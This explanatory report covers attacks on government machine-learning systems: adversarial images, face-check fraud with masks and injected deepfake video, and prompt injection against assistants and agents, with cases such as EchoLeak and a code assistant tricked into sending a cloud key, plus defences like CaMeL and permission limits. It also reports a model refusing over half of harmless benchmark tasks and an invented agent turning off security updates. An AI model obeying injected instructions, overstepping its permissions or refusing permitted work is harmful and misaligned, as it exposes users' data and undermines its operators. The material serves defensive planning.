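Face matchers and image classifiers are usually deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of weighted sums with a non-linear step between them, so the effect of a change depends on the original input. For a tiny change, the network still behaves almost like a linear score, with local slopes in place of the weights. An attacker who has the model can calculate these slopes, use them to change the input slightly, and repeat the process from the new input.

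A photograph also gives the attacker far more values to change than a form does. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 brightness values. If every slope is 0.001 and the attacker raises every value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 1.5, though a viewer would probably not notice the change to the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation of the weakness in 2015.

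No practical formula gives the exact worst case for a large network. A successful attack proves the model is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean the attack was weak. Some defences make the model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model harder to fool, and a different attack then succeeds. Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026), an open-source testing framework with more than 50 attacks, includes a check for this problem.

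Adversarial training is the most studied defence. For each training example, the program searches for the change within ε that raises the model's error the most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered example. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

the average over all examples of max L(w, x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where L is the error and y is the correct answer. The search makes training several times slower.

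Adversarial training makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model correctly classifies 93.6 per cent of untouched images, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy falls to 75.3 per cent when an attacker can shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the robust models average 73.1 per cent on untouched images and 46.7 per cent under attacks of up to 4 steps. On untouched images, they are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so better ones may exist.

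An agency can use such figures to judge whether the protection is worthwhile. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong, as undefended models usually come close to doing in these tests, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7 per cent of the images. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls to about 0.8 per cent. Attacks might plausibly be that common against a face check that guards payments, but they would not be against a pothole detector.

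Retraining a model on known manipulations gives it only narrow protection. A face matcher retrained to resist faint changes across a whole photograph may still accept someone wearing a convincing mask.

Certified robustness offers a proof instead of a test result. The linear score has one already: when all three facts can move by 0.5, any claim with a total above 1.39 + 0.8 = 2.19 goes to an investigator whatever the applicant does within those limits. For deep networks, a common method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put in its standard form in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If a share p of the copies would give that answer, no change smaller than R can alter it, where

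R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R limits the size of the whole change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of the earlier photograph, alters each value by less than half a brightness step. Turning a single white pixel black is a change of about 1.7, so the proof would not cover even a tiny sticker. The agency would also have to run the model hundreds or thousands of times for each image and accept lower accuracy. For most agencies, certification seems useful for simple scores but still too weak for photographs.

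### Attacks on government face checks

Criminals have fooled government face checks without any of this mathematics. Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch filed at least 180 false unemployment claims under stolen identities in California, which used a private company, ID.me, to verify claimants. According to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California), the state approved dozens of the claims, costing the state and federal governments at least $3.4 million. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K*, which gives an earlier estimate of the loss, reports that he wore a large curly wig to verify fake driver's licences. His selfies matched the licences because both showed him in disguise.

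In China, a group active from 2018 bought high-definition photographs of real people and used an app to turn them into videos of the people nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. A modified phone then sent the videos to the tax authority's platform in place of the camera's feed. The group issued fake tax invoices worth 500 million yuan, about $76 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*.

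The largest of these attacks by number of accounts was in Brazil. Souza Júnior (2025), in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, writes that a gang used deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks to get into about 3,000 accounts on gov.br, the government's sign-in platform. The gang took account holders' money and obtained loans through the benefits app Meu INSS, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) reports. The police operation took place on 13 May and involved five arrest warrants and 16 search warrants, according to Brownpipe's *Operação policial mira grupo que burlava biometria facial no Gov.br*.

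Cheaper methods also work against weaker systems. Staff at a neighbourhood committee in Wenzhou, China, wore printed photographs of their colleagues' faces to clock in for them, according to Frank on Fraud's *Chinese Workers Caught Using Paper Face Masks to Bypass Facial Recognition* (2025).

Beyond face and identity checks, there is little public evidence of evasion against government systems. There seems to be no public case of a ring that worked out an agency's fraud or audit-selection score and tailored its claims to avoid being flagged. Even the cases involving face checks come from prosecutors, police and the press, so they cover only people who were caught and don't show how often evasion succeeds.

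The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has better evidence on how well commercial products resist such attacks, because it tests the products in a laboratory. In its 2025 round, 10 of 16 systems that match a selfie to an identity document met all the minimum thresholds, and five met stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Document checkers did worse, with only one of seven meeting the target for catching fakes and a different one meeting the target for accepting genuine documents (Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*). Fake documents are also readily available. Thubron's *US arrests OnlyFake operator* describes a website that made at least 10,000 of them, as images that customers could upload to remote checks.

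DHS also tested liveness detection, which checks whether a real person is in front of the camera. The best of 18 products missed no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. In an earlier round, four products stopped every attack, while another missed 88 per cent of those that used screens and printouts (Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*). An agency that buys liveness detection without asking for test results could get a product that misses most of these attacks. Even a product that stops every mask and printout may not detect a video sent in place of the camera's picture. In September 2026 DHS extended its testing to deepfakes and AI-generated documents (Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*).

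### Defences around the model

A primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that robustness is most likely to come from the whole system, through redundant components and human oversight, because attackers tend to defeat defences built into the model. The primer is several years old, but the face cases support its advice.

Input checks can reject some manipulated material before the model sees it. Software can compare the answers on a form with each other and with other records, or look for signs that a video did not come from the phone's own camera. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) argues for adding the video check, called injection attack detection, to liveness tests. This check might have stopped the Chinese group, which used moving faces made to pass a liveness test.

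Every check also turns away some honest people. New York used ID.me for its unemployment claims, and New York Focus' *New York’s Chosen AI Keeps Users From Collecting Unemployment* reports complaints from applicants who had trouble with the face check, some of whom waited weeks or months for the company to answer. An agency that tightens a check therefore needs to offer another route, such as an office appointment, with enough staff to keep the wait short.

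Several checks are stronger than one only if they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of fakes independently, only 0.1 per cent of fakes get past all three. But a face match and a liveness test that use the same video can both fail when an attacker replaces that video, so the second test may add little. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly stops 5 per cent of honest applicants, three independent checks stop about 14 per cent of them at least once.

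Evidence other than the face checks helped expose Jaklitsch. According to the fraud blog Frank on Fraud, he reused phone numbers and selfies and had the benefit cards sent to the same address. Counting claims per address might have flagged the fraud even if every face check had passed. Searching for the same face under different names is another independent signal, but it requires comparing each applicant with a whole database of other people, most of whom are honest.

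Random audits catch people who have learned to get a low score. If an agency fully investigates 1 per cent of claims chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one from a ring that files 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Investigators still have to recognise the fraud and trace the ring's other claims. Most people selected at random will have done nothing wrong, so the agency should pay them during the investigation.

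Human review adds most when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as from a call to the employer. A reviewer who sees the same forged documents may make the same mistake. Spanish police accuse a man of trying 38 times to pass a private certificate company's video identity checks with a live face-swap. He lit forged cards with coloured bulbs to imitate the security features of real ones. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) reports that the false face slipped briefly during a live call, revealing his own. Police have not said how many earlier attempts succeeded, so the case is weak evidence that people can spot deepfakes. Face-swapping software will probably glitch less often in future.

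### Secrecy and the duty to explain

Many of these defences work better if attackers know little about them. US law lets the IRS withhold how it selects tax returns for audit if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for possible benefit fraud. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because people might adapt their behaviour to them. The court held that the law behind SyRI was too opaque to justify the intrusion into private life. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model singles out poor neighbourhoods.

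Secrecy can also protect a supplier or an agency from embarrassment. CyberScoop's *Documents shed light on ID.me's messaging to states* describes records showing that ID.me compared benefit applicants with a wider database of faces while encouraging states to dispel the idea that it did so. A matching model's weights would help an attacker, but applicants have good reason to know that a company searches a database.

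DHS limits what it publishes about its tests of document checkers, which poses a similar problem for buyers. It withheld the error rates from an earlier test to avoid helping fraudsters, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. It published the 2025 document results without vendors' names. Omitting the names makes the results less useful to forgers, but agencies can't tell which products to avoid. A sensible compromise is for the agency to require each bidder to share its own DHS results in confidence.

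An agency can justify keeping the rule that selects claims for checking fairly secret if the check is quick and the final decision is made separately, on evidence that the claimant sees in full. Secrecy is harder to justify for the benefits agency's fraud score, because the agency withholds payment during the investigation and a family may miss its rent. Limiting the hold to a short period or paying part of the claim in the meantime would reduce the harm.

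The letter can then give reasons without giving thresholds. It might read: "We have paused your payment because your declared income is lower than the figure your employer reported. Please send your last three payslips." An honest claimant learns what to correct, while a dishonest one learns only that the agency checks payroll reports, which are hard to fake. A letter citing the age of the bank account would help a fraud ring much more. If the agency would be unwilling to give a fact as a reason, it has good reason to leave that fact out of the score or use it only to select claims for a quick check. Auditors and appeal judges can inspect the weights and thresholds under a duty of confidentiality.

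Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except a secret key, which its owner can replace if it leaks. A fraud-scoring model has no such key, since its weights stay the same until the agency retrains it. Random audits are the closest equivalent, because an agency can publish its audit rate without revealing which claims it will audit.

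## Limiting what assistants and agents can be tricked into doing

Prompt injection can do more harm than manipulating a fraud score, which changes only the score. Someone who hides an instruction in a letter that an assistant reads may be able to use any file or tool the assistant can access.

### Why a model can mistake a letter for an order

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat, for instance to make a public chatbot ignore its rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. The indirect kind is usually worse for an agency because the person using the assistant is an honest caseworker, whose access the attacker can then use.

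Security staff often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A badly written website that looks people up by surname inserts whatever the visitor types into a command in SQL, the language of databases. If the visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a surname, the database will run it. Programmers solved this with the parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately, so the database never runs what the visitor typed.

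David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from instructions in SQL. A model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data. A developer can put labels around untrusted text, but the labels are only more tokens. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the labelled text, but it cannot rule this out.

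He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. In his view, an organisation that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be using a language model for the wrong job. His argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future model that separates instructions from data, but an official approving a system this year can't count on one.

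### Demonstrations and real attacks

*Prompt Injections* (18 March 2026), from the Center for Internet Security, describes prompt injection as a threat that is probably increasing for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. The centre, a non-profit that runs a threat-sharing network for these governments, bases this on their wide adoption of generative AI, the models' susceptibility, and attackers' intent to target them. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that in a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82 per cent said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier.

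Evidence of actual attacks is more limited. The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), a press release about the paper, refers to real-world examples in which attackers stole data, but Help Net Security presents the paper's cases mainly as proofs of concept.

| Case | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Code assistant | Instructions hidden in a documentation page made it send code and a cloud access key to an outside address | Demonstration |
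| Morris II | An email made an assistant write more emails containing the same instructions and private information | Demonstration |
| GeminiJack | Instructions in shared documents or calendar entries could make Google's workplace search leak data | Flaw in a live product, which Google changed; no reported victims |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An update to a coding tool told its agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers | Real tampering with a released product, patched in two days; no reported damage |

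The Amazon Q case was the closest to a real attack, and it came through a supplier's update, so screening incoming email would not have stopped it.

The centre sells penetration testing, and one of its six recommendations is to include AI in penetration tests. The other five are sensible even if the threat grows slowly. They are for governments to set rules for staff use, limit what AI tools can access, keep a list of what they can access, train staff, and require a person's approval before a tool runs code or makes a high-impact change.

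The best-documented flaw in an office assistant is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails, files and chats that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could send an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into an answer that leaked the information as soon as the answer appeared on screen, without the employee clicking on anything.

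Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites the screen could contact. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains from public accounts how the researchers got past all three. The list failed because it included a Microsoft service that could pass data to sites not on the list. Reddy and Gujral match the failures to controls in NIST's standard catalogue, such as least privilege and information flow enforcement, so an official can ask a vendor about them in familiar terms. They did not reproduce the attack.

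EchoLeak has been called a real-world exploit because it worked against a product in use, but it has no known victims. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, CISA's assessment from three days after disclosure lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers, according to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025).

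Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, partly because it found further problems in May after a first attempt in April. Customers did not know about the flaw during that time and could not have patched it, because Microsoft had to make the fix on its own servers. An agency could have reduced its exposure only by limiting in advance which files Copilot could open and whose emails it could read.

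### Training and filters lower the rate

Developers train models to ignore instructions in material they read, and newer models are much better at it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models against 949 attacks each in an extended version of AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI used. With no added defence, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's instructions in 36.1 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.6 per cent. Of the newer models, Claude Fable 5 did so in 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

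GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable despite scoring zero in this test. The result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent, and the attacks were fixed in advance. The team notes that in a larger exercise, attackers who adapted to their targets broke every leading model they tried. Caution may also lead models to refuse legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, though the team suspects that it recognised the benchmark as a security test and would refuse less in real use.

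Even a low success rate gives limited protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each email has a 1.5 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 differently worded emails has a 78 per cent chance of at least one success.

Filters are separate programs that screen text before the model reads it. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including several filters, against an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each attack over six rounds, guided only by how often each version succeeded. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, but the rewritten attacks succeeded in 28.0 per cent of cases. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also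 reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agents needed.

The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, and between 43 and 64 per cent of the time when the request named the action. An agency can apply this finding at little cost by giving staff buttons for specific tasks, such as "list the requests received today", instead of an open text box.

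A filter is still worth having if it is cheap and doesn't block much legitimate mail. It stops crude attacks, and staff may be able to tell from its log that someone is practising attacks. But an agency should design the rest of the system to assume that an attack will sometimes get through.

### Removing permissions from a records assistant

Suppose a city clerk's office sets up an assistant to handle public-records requests that arrive by email. The assistant can read the inbox, search all the city's files, open web pages, send email, publish to the records portal and edit the log of requests. An attacker sends a request with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them. The table shows what the attacker could still do as the office removes one permission after another.

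| Permission removed | What a successful injection could still do |
|---|---|
| None | Email confidential files to the attacker, send fraudulent messages from the city's address, and delete the request from the log |
| Editing the log | The same, except that the log still shows the request |
| Sending email (the assistant drafts and a clerk sends) | Publish the files on the portal, or leak their contents through a web address that the assistant opens |
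| Publishing to the portal | Leak the contents through a web address |
| Opening web pages, including links and images that load in its answers | Put confidential details in a draft, which leak if the clerk sends it |
| Searching all files (it can now search only records cleared for release) | Put other requesters' names and addresses from the inbox in a draft |
| Reading the whole inbox (it now sees one message at a time) | Give the clerk a false description of the attacker's own request |

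By the last row, the model is as easy to fool as it was at the start, but the attacker has little to gain, and the clerk can check the description against the original email.

If an office can make only one change, restricting the file search protects the most secrets, but the assistant could still send thousands of fraudulent emails in the city's name. Stopping it from sending email prevents those, but leaves two other ways to get files out.

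An attacker can make an assistant leak data only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that an outsider can influence, and has some way to send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The records assistant has to read outsiders' emails, so the office must remove either its access to private data or every outward channel. Such channels are easy to miss, because data can leave through a calendar invitation or an image in an answer, not just through an email. Removing one of the three conditions does not prevent other kinds of harm, such as an agent deleting records.

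David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a stranger who emails the clerk's office isn't allowed to search the city's files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search them while it reads his email.

The assistant also needs its own account. If it logs in as the clerk, it can open everything the clerk can, including personnel files that have nothing to do with records requests, and the system's logs will record its actions as the clerk's. With a separate account, the office can limit the assistant's access, see what it did, and switch it off without locking the clerk out.

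These restrictions make the assistant less useful. The final version can sort requests and match them to published records, but it can't search unreleased files, which is often the slow part of the job. The office could set up another assistant that searches those files but never sees the incoming email. A clerk would read the request and type in the dates, department and search words. This assistant would still read old letters written by outsiders, so it should have no way to send data outside the office, and a clerk should check and redact whatever it finds.

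### Preventing an email from choosing the action

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, automates much of this separation. It uses two language models and an ordinary program that supervises them.

Suppose the clerk asks the system to acknowledge today's requests and log the subject of each. A planning model receives the clerk's instruction but not the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, gets the subject of each, sends a standard acknowledgement and updates the log. Another model, which has no tools, reads each email and returns its subject. The supervising program runs the planning model's code and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the agency's policies, which might, for example, allow an acknowledgement to go only to the address the request came from.

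A malicious email can make the logged subject false, but it can't add a step that searches the city's files, because the model that wrote the plan never read the email. The email can still influence a choice already in the plan. For example, if the plan includes alerting a supervisor about urgent requests, an attacker can make a request look urgent.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out other gaps. The design treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a clerk who pastes a stranger's text into the instruction bypasses the protection. It also does not check the system's final output to the user, so a summary can still pass on a false instruction.

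CaMeL also completes fewer tasks, because the planning model must write the whole program before any model has read the emails. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67 per cent in the original tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it on 112 professional tasks, with a lead agent dividing each task among specialised agents. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

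The worst result for CaMeL comes from *ActGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defence. On open-ended tasks with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, whereas an undefended agent completed 47 per cent when nobody attacked it. The comparison uses an old model and favours the paper's own defence, but it suggests that CaMeL is poorly suited to vague requests.

Less strict designs reduce an agent's performance less. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent and ROPE each reduced it by at most 7 points. Progent limits an agent's tools to those the user's request calls for, while ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value back to the user. Adapted attacks still succeeded against Progent in 7.7 per cent of cases on GPT-4o-mini. Some of the researchers who ran these tests also developed ROPE, so its results need independent confirmation.

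CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to email a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The lead agent included the resulting text in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the summary to an outsider. The team's solution passes instructions and data between agents separately. In their larger test, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the new version. The new version lowered completion on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

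CaMeL needs extra model calls, and Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at the speeds of older models. That delay would annoy someone using a live chat but hardly matters to an office that takes days to reply. Upkeep is a bigger problem for a small agency, because somebody has to write and maintain a policy for every tool.

For a routine task, the office may not need a planning model. A programmer can write the acknowledgement procedure once, as ordinary software, and use a language model only to extract the subject of each email. This gives similar protection against new actions, and the office knows exactly what the procedure will do. It works only for tasks the office can describe in advance, but these include much clerical work.

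### Why approval fails at 400 requests a day

Human approval is a strong safeguard when the approver has time to check each action. Suppose a clerk has two hours a day to review 400 actions proposed by the records assistant, or 18 seconds for each. If it takes two minutes to open the original email and check the attachment, reviewing all 400 properly would take more than 13 hours.

The clerk also gets almost no practice at spotting attacks. If ten of the 100,000 requests made over 250 working days are malicious, the clerk sees about 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. Tallam and Miller warn that people who see too many security prompts start to approve them by reflex. If the approval screen shows the assistant's own summary, an attacker's injected instructions can shape that too. The screen should take the recipient's address and the attached file directly from the email system,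 and mark any address the office has never written to.

Tallam and Miller propose matching the check to the risk. Reading open data would need no approval, a change within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if it involved untrusted data, and an irreversible or external action would need the strictest check. In the clerk's office, perhaps 380 of the 400 daily actions are acknowledgements. If ordinary software fixes their wording and sends them only to the address each request came from, an injection cannot change them, and they need no approval. The clerk then has six minutes for each of the other 20. The office can test the checks by occasionally adding a fake bad request and seeing whether the clerk rejects it.

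### The allied guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the 30-page document contains more than 100 recommendations, which do not have the force of law. The guidance divides the risks into five categories and illustrates each with an invented scenario.

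| Risk | Scenario | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts, so an attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses can approve payments | Give each agent its own identity, the least access it needs, and credentials that expire |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, and an attacker moves from it to billing and refunds | Check permission for every request and isolate agents from each other |
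| Behaviour | A user asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs, and it does both | Set explicit prohibitions and require a person's approval to delete logs |
| Structural | Agents overload the system with requests, accept each other's errors and select a malicious tool | Allow only approved tools and versions, and limit the use of resources |
| Accountability | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it | Log every tool call and handoff, and name a responsible person |

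Some of these risks can arise without an attacker. The guidance gives the example of an agent that has to keep a system running and turns off security updates because they cause restarts. Limiting permissions therefore also protects an agency from an agent's mistakes.

The agencies do not rank their recommendations, which makes it hard for an office that can adopt only a few to choose. Narrow access and fixed sequences of actions seem the best place to start, since they limit the damage even after an injection has tricked the model. Having several agents approve a riskier action looks weaker, because the same text may trick every agent built on the same model. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also recommend human approval, with the system's designers or operators, never the agent, deciding when it is necessary.

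Its most important advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and to extend their access in stages. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. Read strictly, the restriction on sensitive information would keep an agent away from the city's confidential files. It might also rule out the agent the IRS is preparing for scanned mail, since taxpayers' letters are often sensitive.

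The clerk's office could begin by having the assistant suggest a department for each request while clerks keep sorting the mail themselves and compare the results. If the suggestions are good and the assistant does well against test attacks, it could start drafting replies, and later the office could automate the standard acknowledgements. The office would let the assistant search confidential files last, if at all.

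## Testing a system and deciding whether to authorise it

When an agency puts a model into use or gives an assistant more access, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In a US federal agency, a senior official does this by signing the authorization to operate (ATO), the step the Department of Agriculture had missed for most of its AI tools. The standard controls reveal little about whether an attacker could fool the model, so the official also has to ask for tests.

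### How agencies choose controls

The controls come from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, NIST's catalogue of roughly a thousand security and privacy measures. Each has a code, such as AC-06 for the sixth control in the access control family. A number in brackets after the code marks an enhancement, an addition that strengthens the basic control.

An agency starts by rating the harm it would suffer if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each rating is low, moderate or high, and the highest rating determines the baseline, a standard set of controls. The benefits agency might rate its fraud score moderate for confidentiality and integrity, and low for availability because investigators could go back to choosing claims by hand. The system would then be moderate overall, with a baseline of nearly 300 controls and enhancements. The agency tailors this set by dropping what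 does not apply, adding what is missing and filling in blanks, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An assessor checks whether the controls work and reports to the official.

An agency could use this procedure to protect a model against evasion or poisoning. But NIST wrote the catalogue for all IT systems, so each agency has to work out for itself how vulnerability scanning applies to a set of twenty weights. A control overlay lets specialists do that work once for everyone who runs the same kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, they can select controls from the catalogue, modify them for unusual risks, add guidance and fill in the parts that the controls leave blank.

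### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST proposed a series of overlays for machine learning systems in August 2025. Four volumes cover five use cases, and another gives the overview and method.

| Use case | Example from a public agency | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | The fraud score | 8605A |
| Adapting and using generative AI | An assistant that summarises letters | 8605B |
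| Developing AI | A contractor that trains either of these | 8605C |
| Using a single agent | An assistant that can send email | 8605D |
| Using several agents together | Agents that pass requests to each other | 8605D |

Only the predictive volume has published controls, in an annotated outline that NIST (2026) wrote for a workshop on 14 January. NIST had aimed to release a first public draft around the end of 2025. In the outline, it moved that date to June 2026 at the latest and planned final versions of every volume for 2027, if resources allow. In early December 2026, the outline was still the newest document listed on the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.

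On 20 October, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because of the September executive order on vocabulary, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The page has the new title, but NIST did not change earlier documents, so a search for the overlays needs to include both names.

The outline covers the use of predictive models to forecast when equipment will need maintenance and to screen job applicants' CVs. The CV screener is much more like the fraud score, because outsiders with something to gain write its inputs and the employer later updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. NIST works through 11 controls as examples and lists nearly 50 more for possible inclusion, including penetration testing, provenance and differential privacy. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so an agency could apply that baseline in full and still lack them.

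NIST keeps the wording of all 11 controls and adds explanation. It also fills in one blank, suggesting that agencies scan for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. This should make the overlay easy to adopt, because assessors already know the controls. But NIST gives no pass mark for an attack test in the outline, and it assumes that the agency already has the whole moderate baseline in place, which the GAO audits of basic security give some reason to doubt.

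### Three controls on a server and on a model

Least privilege (AC-06) on an ordinary server means that each clerk can open only the files their job requires. NIST applies the same rule to the programs around a model. The training pipeline, the service that produces scores and the monitoring software could each have a separate identity, with access only to the datasets, model files and computing power they need. At the benefits agency, the retraining program could read old claims and save a candidate model, but it could not put that model into use. The scoring service could load the approved model but could not read old claims, so an intruder who took over the service would get the model's weights without those records.

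Impact analysis (CM-04) normally means checking what a patch might break before installing it. A change to a machine learning system can leave everything running and still alter the decisions. Suppose a new version of the claim form records a blank account age as zero months instead of "unknown". Everyone who leaves the box blank now appears to have a brand-new account, which adds 0.9 to the total. One claim's total rises from 0.8 to 1.7 and its score from 0.69 to 0.85, so the agency holds the payment, even though there was no attack and no error message. NIST therefore extends the analysis to the data pipeline, the machine learning libraries and the model's behaviour. For the fraud score, that means running a fixed set of old claims through the system before and after each change.

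Preventing exfiltration (SC-07(10)) usually means blocking large uploads and connections to unfamiliar addresses, but a model can also leak through its normal answers. A contractor could work out the fraud score's weights with 21 queries, which generate less traffic than loading a web page and which a firewall would not normally block. NIST wants agencies to protect deployed models against leaks through normal use, and to decide how often to test based on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. The benefits agency could give a tester a contractor's login and see how much of the model the tester can reconstruct.

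An agency can use these explanations without waiting for a final overlay, because tailoring is already part of the procedure. But it should treat the details with some caution. For example, NIST's text on real-time monitoring (SI-04(02)) discusses poisoning, evasion and extraction, but the accompanying reference covers only extraction.

### Other guidance, and which of it is binding

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is broader than the overlays. The draft, numbered IR 8596, lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve under the six functions of NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A chief security officer could use it to set priorities for a year, then use an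 overlay to choose controls for one system. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but in mid-November the project page, renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is more useful for planning tests. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Most attacks have a code, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so testers can report which attacks they tried and which they left out. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. The March 2025 edition is the current final version. They published a draft successor on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately.

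The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code's 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Developers are to test a system before release, and the organisations that run it are to test it again before deployment, preferably with independent testers. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. A buyer can cite the standard's numbered requirements in a contract more easily than general advice.

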